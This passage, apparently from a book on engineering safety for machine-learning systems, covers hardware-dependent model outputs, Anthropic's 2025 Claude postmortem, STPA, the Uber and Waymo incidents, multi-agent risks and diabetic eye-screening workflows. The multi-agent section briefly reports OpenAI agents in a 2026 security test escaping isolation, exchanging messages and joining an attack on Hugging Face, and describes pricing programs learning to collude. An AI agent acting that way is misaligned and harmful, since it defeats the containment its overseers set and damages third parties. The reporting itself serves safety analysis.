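A third model, H2O Lightning 4B, returns a probability for each option. It scored 80% on both machines and gave the same answer on both for 97 of 100 questions. But on 32 questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. A difference that large could move an eye photograph's score from 0.58 on a workstation to 0.41 on a tablet. With a threshold of 0.5, the clinic would refer the patient if it used the workstation and send them home if it used the tablet.

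The Mac and the board had different chips and supporting software, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. That hardly matters to a product team, because its customers get the whole combination. The board also took 12 to 17 times as long to answer, and H2O needed about 17 seconds per question. Three other models never answered a question on the board. One failed because the conversion software didn't support one of its mathematical operations. Another had converted successfully, but the board's software couldn't prepare it to run.

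Pazienza found changes in a very different kind of model, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. For each input and seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices), it generates five candidate structures and ranks them. Pazienza ran 60 inputs with five seeds each on two generations of Google's TPU. The top-ranked candidate differed between the two generations in 18.0% of the 300 predictions. Recompiling the model on the same TPU never changed the top-ranked candidate, but recompiling it on one type of Nvidia GPU did in 7.3% of predictions, so using the same chip does not always produce the same answer.

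The practical effect was smaller than one might expect from the 18% figure, because the competing candidates were usually very similar. Across the main platform comparisons, the top-ranked structure switched between correct and incorrect in only 3.3% to 3.7% of predictions, compared with about 10% for a new seed. But users expect a new seed to change the result, and AlphaFold 3 does not warn them that a different chip might do the same. Pazienza's exploratory analysis links the changes to near-ties between the two best candidates. Higher precision largely removed the changes, but only when both the core of the model and its multiplications used it. Results from five types of chip then matched on nearly every prediction.

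### Models on somebody else's servers

A team that buys access to a model over the internet may not know which chips run it. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

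From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Reliability also differed by provider, because the fault was much rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

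Separately, a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the answer to an English question.

The third fault was in the XLA compiler. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing from the most probable next words, and the servers used an approximate method to find them faster. The compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. Switching on debugging tools could also change the bug's behaviour. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related precision problem. It appeared when they fixed that problem and removed the workaround in August 2025. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests that either TPU fault affected.

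Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a small fault may not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the faults.

A fault in 0.8% of requests is also easy to miss by chance. If each test prompt had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, a set of 100 prompts would miss those servers about 45% of the time (0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a tester who started on a correct one would probably have stayed there. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most probable words and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use.

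A language model's answers can vary even when nothing is broken. On its most predictable setting, a model always chooses the next word with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and others investigated why the text often differs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), by the software vendor Morph, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts.

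The post, which Willison (2025) quotes, argues that the texts differ mainly because the load on the server changes, rather than because parallel calculations inside a chip finish in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. This happens on ordinary processors and TPUs as well as GPUs, so changing the type of chip won't prevent it. All the texts matched when the calculations kept the same order for every batch size. Morph puts the overhead of this method at about 34%, which a chatbot company may not want to accept but a medical-device company might.

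### Comparing platforms answer by answer

The eye-screening team can test for all of these differences with one set of cases.

1. The team lists every platform it supports, including the device, operating system, compiler, precision and camera.
2. It runs the same saved photographs, with known correct grades, on every platform. Because the files are identical, any difference comes from the computer or its software.
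3. It checks for invalid numbers before it looks at the scores.
4. It repeats the run on each platform after recompiling the software, to learn how much the platform differs from itself. If the model runs on a server, the team also varies the load.
5. It compares the answers one by one with those from a reference platform. It counts how many became wrong and how many became right, and records how far the scores moved and how long each answer took.
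6. It photographs the same eyes with every supported camera and compares the answers again.

Suppose the model is right about 9,500 of 10,000 photographs on the workstation. On the tablet, 30 of those correct answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.8%, but 40 people get a different result.

Those 40 cases also give the team strong evidence that the tablet is slightly less accurate than the workstation. If the two were equally accurate, each changed answer would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Michelson and colleagues also used. For LFM2's split of 79 to 59, the figure was 11%, so they couldn't rule out chance as the reason for its lower score on the board. A team that treated 95.0% and 94.8% as results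 from two unrelated sets of photographs would have to allow for chance differences of about 0.6 points, and would miss the loss.

The count doesn't measure how much the changes matter. Thirty new errors on patients with severe disease are much worse than 30 on patients with mild disease, so a specialist should look at the photographs.

The team should also decide in advance how much difference it will accept. Michelson and colleagues allowed the probabilities of one converted model to change by up to 0.001. On two of ten test questions, they changed by up to 0.002. All ten answers still matched, but the researchers didn't run the model on the board. H2O's publisher allows differences of up to 0.05 in its own checks. A sensible limit for the eye clinic depends on how many patients have scores close to the threshold.

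### Limiting the platforms or adding a cut-off

The work of testing every platform grows quickly. Four tablets, three versions of the operating system and five cameras make 60 combinations. If the team supports one tablet, one version and two cameras, it has to test only two combinations, but a clinic with different equipment must buy the supported equipment or do without the system. For a new product, the short list is usually better, because the team can add equipment as it collects evidence.

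The software also has to enforce the list. Steimers and Schneider describe the order of preference in ISO/IEC Guide 51: safe design first, then safeguards and protective devices, and finally information for users. A program that will not start with an untested camera is therefore better than a warning in the manual, which the nurse may never read.

For some harms, the team can add protection that doesn't depend on software. The device company's products contain a laser, and their safety system is electronic hardware on a separate board that software can't access. If the device becomes unsafe, the board can switch off the power and the laser and close a shutter. Tampering with the board requires opening a hatch, which blocks the whole device. A compiler bug or a rounding difference in the model can't disable this protection. The board still needs testing, but its job is much simpler than grading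 photographs.

A cut-off can prevent only the harms it can detect. A simple sensor can detect when a laser is too strong, but not when the model has called a diseased eye healthy. To catch that error, the clinic needs a second opinion from a person or a different test.

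## How the model interacts with the rest of the system

The software that controls a car's brakes has to coordinate with the software for its steering and acceleration. According to the vehicle security expert from the 2024 interviews, a braking system coordinates its actions across the car between 100 and 1,000 times a second. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 to 20 centimetres between adjustments. He said that the control systems often conflict, and that accelerating is no good while another system is braking. The car can crash even when each part works as its designers intended.

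In his other example, a car's telemetry box records how someone drives, including how they brake, and the carmaker has a duty to keep that data private. Carmakers would normally encrypt it, which scrambles the data so that only someone with the right key can read it. But if the brakes need the same data, an attacker who destroys the key can stop them from working. The expert may have overstated this, because in most cars the pedal also acts on the brakes through hydraulic fluid, though the automatic functions would still fail. Encrypting only the copy of the data that leaves the car would avoid the problem, but a privacy engineer and a brake engineer might each finish their own work without noticing that this is needed.

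### Perrow's theory and Leveson's reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

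Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents like this. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to another, leaving little slack or time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to correct a mistake in room bookings. Perrow thought that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, whatever the operators do. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

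Perrow's theory is hard to test. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objected that it has no clear criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find an interaction that nobody had understood. If a system has had no accident, a supporter of the theory can say that one hasn't happened yet. Other researchers have studied organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. The theory gives a braking team a reason to worry about interactions, but no way to estimate how often they will cause an accident.

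Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees with Perrow that accidents can happen without a broken part, but disagrees that they are inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Software, operators, managers and regulators all place limits on what a system does, and an accident happens when those limits are inadequate or nobody enforces them. This view leads to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that a team can use before an accident, though it doesn't make Perrow's theory any easier to test.

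### STPA applied to automatic braking

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, divides the method into four steps. A simplified analysis of automatic braking might go as follows.

1. **Losses.** The team wants to prevent deaths and injuries, inside the car and outside it. It then lists the states that could lead to them. The car may be too close to something ahead to stop in time, or it may slow so sharply that the driver behind can't react. (The handbook calls these states hazards, which is a broader use of the word than ISO's.)
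2. **Control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. A model identifies objects ahead and passes them to the braking controller. The controller commands the brakes, and sensors in the wheels report the car's speed. The driver and the cruise control can also change the speed.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to mistime it, or to end it too early or too late.
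4. **Causes.** The team works out how each unsafe action could come about, including ways that involve no broken part.

The third and fourth steps could produce a table like this one:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't brake for a pedestrian | The driver's foot is on the accelerator, and the controller treats that as a decision to override it |
| It brakes on a clear road with a lorry close behind | The model mistakes a shadow for a person |
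| It brakes a second too late, after the car has travelled another 20 metres | The controller waits for a second sensor to confirm the object |
| It releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian | The model loses sight of the pedestrian for a moment |

Each row leads to a requirement, and the team has to compare these requirements. For example, waiting for a second sensor makes the error in the second row rarer but causes the error in the third. A team that used only failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from parts that fail, could miss this conflict because both sensors are working.

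STPA doesn't provide probabilities, so the team still needs tests to find out how often the model misses a pedestrian. The result also depends on how well the people doing the analysis know the system. In many published comparisons, STPA identifies problems that older methods miss, but most of these comparisons are case studies, and supporters of the method wrote many of them.

### Changing one input to a learned component

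Engineers can often change one part of ordinary software without affecting the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, argues that machine learning makes this much harder, a problem it calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model combines its inputs, and the importance of each input depends on all the others.

A hypothetical car estimates the distance to an object by averaging readings from a camera with a typical error of 1 metre and a radar with a typical error of 2 metres. If the errors are unrelated, the best average weights each sensor by 1 divided by its squared error. The weights are in the ratio 1 to ¼, so the camera gets 80% and the radar 20%. A new camera with a typical error of 2 metres then replaces the old one, and after retraining each sensor gets 50%. The radar is unchanged, but if it reads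 5 metres too far near metal bridges, that fault now adds 2.5 metres to the estimate instead of 1.

Sculley and colleagues warn that a supplier who corrects a badly calibrated input without notice can damage the results of a model that has adapted to the error. Suppose a speed sensor has always read 10% too high, and a braking model has learned the right stopping distances from its readings. At a true speed of 20 metres per second, the sensor shows 22, and the model allows the correct 29 metres on a dry road. The supplier then fixes the sensor. It now shows 20, which the model has learned to associate with a true speed of about 18, so the model allows only 24 metres and the car overshoots by 5 metres.

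### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

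The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The car was travelling at about 39 miles per hour and covered roughly 17 metres during that second, which left 0.2 seconds before the impact.

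The Volvo also had automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and Volvo's brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations were the manufacturer's own, but the NTSB included them in its investigation.

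Both decisions had a sensible purpose, and both left emergency braking to the operator, who had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators.

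The crash fits Leveson's account better than Perrow's. Uber's engineers knew about the one-second wait and the disabled brakes, so neither was an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. A control diagram would have shown that only the operator could still brake in time. This is easier to say after the crash, but most teams would list "the operator is looking elsewhere" as a cause in the fourth step of STPA.

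### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic signals went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Some waited at junctions with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle of the junction (Fortune, 2025).

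Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in uncertain cases, a car could send staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited until they answered. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

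Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it hadn't stopped immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

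Accounts of the blackout differ on how many cars stopped. Waymo had only 829 cars in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm, so a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, can't be right that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stoppages, an average of 1.9 per car. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The total also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour, and Waymo hasn't published the number at dark signals.

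More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, though Waymo notes that some of those cars were parked out of the way. The percentage doesn't show how long the stops lasted beyond the first two minutes, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. One bus was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling 40% more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and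 a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Its count of incidents is probably too low, since staff in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports. The largest number of incidents came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, which cancelled new trips but didn't free the cars already stuck in the road.

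### Why the requests piled up

An invented example shows how quickly such a system can fail. A fleet of 1,000 cars makes one request per car each hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. Thirty staff can answer 30 × 60 = 1,800 requests an hour, well above the 1,000 they receive. Then the signals fail, and each car starts making ten requests an hour. The staff now receive 10,000 requests an hour but can still answer only 1,800, so the backlog grows by 8,200 an hour, or about 137 a minute.

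The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car doesn't make new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving make 1,800 requests an hour in total. At ten requests an hour each, that is 180 cars. The other 820 are stopped, and each stop lasts about 27 minutes (820/1,800 of an hour). About three quarters of the fleet is stopped within 15 minutes.

The tipping point is 1.8 requests per car per hour. Well below it, cars hardly wait, so the average waiting time would give a manager no sign of trouble. Above it, hiring more people helps little, and reducing the number of requests works much better. Twice as many staff would still leave 640 cars standing, and it would take about 167 people to keep up.

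Real staffing is of a similar order. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received during the blackout or how long each one took, so the example can't be used to reconstruct that evening, though it is consistent with several quiet hours followed by a jam within an hour.

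The real queue may have been worse than simple arithmetic suggests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking others. If the car at the front of a jam is twentieth in the queue for help, answering the cars behind it first doesn't get them moving. Smith suggests that companies may lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that treating each car as independent makes such a jam harder to clear. He says he is speculating, but Waymo later told the city that it had introduced a form of triage.

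Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. That seems fair, though making a car wait in the road when its software was uncertain was a design decision. A single car would have passed a test at one dark signal, because it would have requested help, received a prompt answer and driven on.

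Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there don't need to send a request about each signal, as a Waymo director explained in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Cutting the number of requests is the right place to start, but it also removes a check that could matter where police are directing traffic by hand, as they were at some junctions during the blackout. Waymo later recalled its cars over problems that included manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Nothing connects that recall to the blackout fix, but it shows why a car at a dark signal might have good reason to send a request.

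The fix also depends on staff being able to reach the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut affected mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo blames the delays on the backlog, but in an earthquake the cars might get no answers from staff at all. New rules described by Sierra Daily News allow emergency officials to order driverless cars out of an area, and give the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The rules will help with cars that can still drive. During the blackout, the city sent two such warnings about one fire, and 21 minutes after the first, a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo car blocking the street.

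### Forty million cars

The vehicle security expert had described a larger version of this problem before the blackout. He imagined disturbing a car's machine learning until the control system could no longer determine the state of the brakes and stopped the car. He said this was very sensible for one car, but asked what would happen if 40 million vehicles did the same within an hour.

His number is about 48,000 times the number of Waymo cars in the blackout area, and he didn't explain how an attacker could reach so many. The blackout is therefore weak evidence for a disaster on that scale, but it is good evidence for his more general point that a response that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when a whole fleet does it together. This can also happen without an attacker, since a fire caused the blackout.

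How many machines need help at once depends on whether they need it for separate reasons, which the average doesn't show. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars needs help in 1% of hours. If the causes are unrelated, about 10 cars will need help in a typical hour, and more than 20 will need it less than 0.2% of the time, so a company might plan for 25. If all the cars need help in the same hours, the average is still 10, but in one hour out of every hundred the company has 1,000 cars to rescue.

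A team can look for shared causes by asking what all its machines have in common, such as a power supply, a phone network, a map or a software version. It can then simulate the whole fleet using the fallback at once. In the eye clinic, where the system passes unclear photographs to a specialist, a camera update that makes every photograph slightly unclear would send the specialist the whole day's patients. Where a machine waits also matters, because a car needs somewhere to pull over, while a photograph can wait in a folder without harming anyone else.

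### Groups of AI agents

Interactions become harder to predict when several automated systems respond to one another. On 6 May 2010, American stock prices fell steeply and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the two federal market regulators, one investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped to stop the fall. Others have disputed how much of the crash that one seller caused, but the feedback between the programs shows how rules that look reasonable separately can cause problems in combination.

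Those programs followed rules that people had written, but systems that learn can arrive at a harmful pattern that nobody wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to high prices. The market was much simpler than a real one and the programs needed a very long time to learn, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

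An AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to carry out tasks, can affect other agents in many ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the resulting failures into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete or check one another may collude. In one of the report's demonstrations, language models acted as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Models trained on different countries' driving conventions often failed to clear the road, although each convention works well when everyone follows it.

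Much of this research still relies on simulations, small experiments and analogies with markets, but evidence from real systems has begun to appear. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test exchanged messages and took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Testing each agent separately can't reveal such behaviour, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, not counting groups of three or more. A team can reduce the problem by limiting which agents can communicate and recording what they send. It can also run the whole group at its intended size before release, with a way to pause all the agents at once, like the five-second stop on the exchange. The pause needs testing too, because an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave a file locked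 or a payment half finished, and a thousand agents may do so together.

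## Deciding which cases go to the model and which to people

A clinic that buys an eye-screening model has to decide which photographs the model reads, which people read, and whose answer counts when the model and a person disagree. These choices can affect patients as much as the quality of the model does. Crabtree and colleagues point out that the developer's quality management system does not cover these choices, because customers make them after the product goes into service. A product can therefore comply with every rule and still perform badly in a particular clinic.

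### Scotland and England

The device company's director of research compared two national programmes that screen people with diabetes for retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye). In Scotland, one service with a small staff decides which work goes to people and which to computers. In England, the lowest-paid graders look first and pass doubtful cases to higher-paid colleagues. The director said the automation sat in "two different places" and produced different sensitivities and specificities.

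Published accounts support the description of the two services but not the comparison. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues set out what the UK's National Screening Committee wants to know before it changes the English programme in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (2025). They report that Scotland has used an automated grader since 2011, while England still relied entirely on people. The director may have been thinking of English research projects.

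The Scottish software is also an older kind of program that follows rules people wrote. It checks whether a photograph is clear enough and looks for small bulges in the blood vessels and spots of bleeding. *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) describes an audit that the Scottish programme requested before introducing the software, with clinical experts as arbitrators.

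In England, a primary grader looks at every patient's photographs. A secondary grader, who can't see the first result, checks everyone with signs of disease or unusable photographs, plus 10% of the rest. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader decides. Software could filter patients before this process, so that human graders see only those it flags, or it could replace the primary grader.

The software leaves more work for people as a filter than as a replacement. Suppose it flags 4,000 of 10,000 patients, and a primary grader would find signs of disease in 3,000 of those. As a filter, it leaves 4,000 primary readings and 3,100 secondary ones (the 3,000, plus 10% of the other 1,000). As a replacement, it leaves 4,600 secondary readings (the 4,000, plus 10% of the 6,000 it cleared). The filter requires about 50% more human readings, but it gives most flagged patients two readings instead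 of one.

Tufail, Kapetanakis and colleagues (2016) evaluated both positions with English photographs in *An observational study to assess if automated diabetic retinopathy image assessment software*. Software saved money in either position, but fewer patients got the right result than with human grading, mainly because of false alarms. The Scottish program did worst, classifying every English case as diseased or ungradable, so it would have saved the graders no work.

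### Eight systems on the same patients

In the largest English evaluation, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 suppliers to submit their software, and eight took part. The researchers ran all eight systems on photographs from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, and compared the results with the final human grade, which the suppliers never saw. In the table, "referable" disease is disease that is sent for specialist assessment in England.

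| System | Referable disease flagged | Other visits flagged | All visits sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |

A programme that chose NEC over EyeArt would detect roughly 120 more referable cases in this group, but its staff would have to grade about 50,000 more visits. Of these four systems, MONA would save the most work but miss the most disease. All eight systems did much better on severe disease, with a sensitivity of at least 95.8% for the most advanced stage, in which new blood vessels grow. Most of the differences came from mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina.

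The suppliers can also change these figures by changing the threshold. Six of the eight systems had a second threshold that produced fewer false alarms but detected less referable disease. Some of the six still had high sensitivity for the severe stages at that threshold.

EyeArt's measured specificity depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, an earlier version had a specificity of 91.1% across more than 100,000 visits. The newer version's specificity for referable disease was only about 60% in London, where researchers counted a visit as positive if the software found any retinopathy or couldn't assess the photographs. By their figures, about half of the "false alarms" were people with mild retinopathy, which England monitors without a referral. The software had correctly detected their retinopathy,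 but the English programme would still have had to pay someone to look at them.

The study doesn't test the director's claim directly, because the software read stored photographs and nobody acted on its answers. Macdonald and colleagues note that most evaluations measure software in isolation like this. What happens to patients also depends on where the software is used in the workflow and whether the graders behave differently once it is in use.

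### Combining the model with a human reader

An invented example shows how much the rule for combining two readers matters. A clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 500 of them have. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the human reader has 85% and 95%. Their errors are independent, so a case the model gets wrong is no harder for the person than any other.

If the clinic refers a patient only when both readers find disease, the combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. A healthy patient is referred only if both readers are wrong, so the specificity is 1 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 99%. If the clinic refers a patient when either reader finds disease, it misses a case of disease only when both readers do, so the sensitivity is 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 98.5%. The specificity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.

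| Who decides | Missed cases | False referrals | Patients a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Person alone | 75 | 475 | 10,000 |
| Refer if both find disease | 118 | 95 | 2,350 |
| Refer if either finds disease | 8 | 2,280 | 7,650 |

Under the "both" rule, the person reviews only the patients the model flagged. Under the "either" rule, the clinic refers those patients straight away and the person reviews the rest. The same model and the same person miss 118 patients in a clinic that uses the "both" rule and 8 in one that uses the "either" rule, which is the effect the director described. A manager couldn't predict either number from the model's 90% sensitivity alone.

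In practice, readers' errors are rarely independent, because a cataract or a small pupil can spoil a photograph for every reader. Rudnicka and colleagues found that human graders and some of the systems missed severe disease more often in older patients. The researchers suggest that poor image quality is the likely reason.

A second reader helps less when both readers make the same errors. Let m be the share of diseased patients whom both readers miss. With the figures above, the "either" rule has a sensitivity of 1 − m, and the "both" rule has a sensitivity of 0.75 + m. If the errors are independent, m is 1.5%. It can be at most 10%, when the person misses everyone the model misses. The "either" rule would then miss 50 patients, as many as the model alone, and the "both" rule would miss 75, as many as the person alone. If the false alarms also overlap completely, the false referrals match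 those of one reader working alone, so adding the other changes nothing.

Breast screening provides some evidence of how far errors overlap. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier X-rays of 119 women with interval cancers. In 82 of them (69%), the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight, so another person reading the X-rays would probably not have helped those women.

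A model may still detect patterns that people miss. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, about 45% of interval cancers had received the highest of the AI's ten risk scores at screening. Many healthy women also get the top score, and somebody still has to decide whom to recall, so this doesn't mean the AI would have detected 45% of these cancers. But it suggests that the model and the radiologists make partly different errors.

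A team can measure how often the model and the clinic's own readers make the same mistakes by having them grade the same photographs separately. The team then counts the diseased cases that both missed and the false alarms that both raised.

### Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false referral. If a miss is k times as bad, the total harm in the example is k × missed cases + false referrals. The "both" rule does the least harm when k is below about 9, and the "either" rule when k is above about 27. Between those values, the person alone does less harm than any arrangement that includes the model, if we ignore the cost of reading 10,000 patients' photographs.

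The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single reader. Suppose that a patient's probability of disease is p, that missing a case costs M, and that a false referral costs F. Referral is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false referral, the clinic should refer everyone with a probability above 1/21, or about 5%. This works only if the model's scores are true probabilities, so that about 5 in 100 patients with a score of 5% have the disease. The team has to check this with local patients.

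The calculation is easy compared with agreeing on how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. The device company's principal data scientist told Crabtree and colleagues that the company hadn't done an economic analysis. He argued that missing a case of a slow disease may be less serious than it sounds, because the patient comes back and somebody may detect it then. A false alarm worries the patient and takes a specialist's time, so it could cost the health system more.

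This is plausible for mild disease. Of 18,887 London visits by people with referable disease but good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy. Most of the other missed patients went to local monitoring. But the argument is weaker if the same model reads the next photograph. If its errors were independent, a model that misses 10% of cases would miss the same patient twice 1% of the time. If something about the eye caused the first miss, a second is much more likely. Since October 2023, England has also screened people with two clear results in a row every two years instead of every year, so a missed patient may wait longer to be screened again.

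False alarms can also cause missed treatment. Macdonald and colleagues warn that even a small fall in specificity across a national programme can lengthen hospital waiting lists and delay care for people who need it. The harm also depends on where the false alarm goes. A grader can deal with one in a few minutes, but a patient referred straight to a hospital has to take a day off. A threshold that suits a system that filters cases for graders may therefore be a bad choice for one that makes referrals by itself.

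A threshold that works on stored images can also fail on live ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 old cases from five British screening services. The system was then run at 12 sites without affecting care. The new data differed from the old, and the researchers had to reset the threshold.

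### Letting the model pass cases to people

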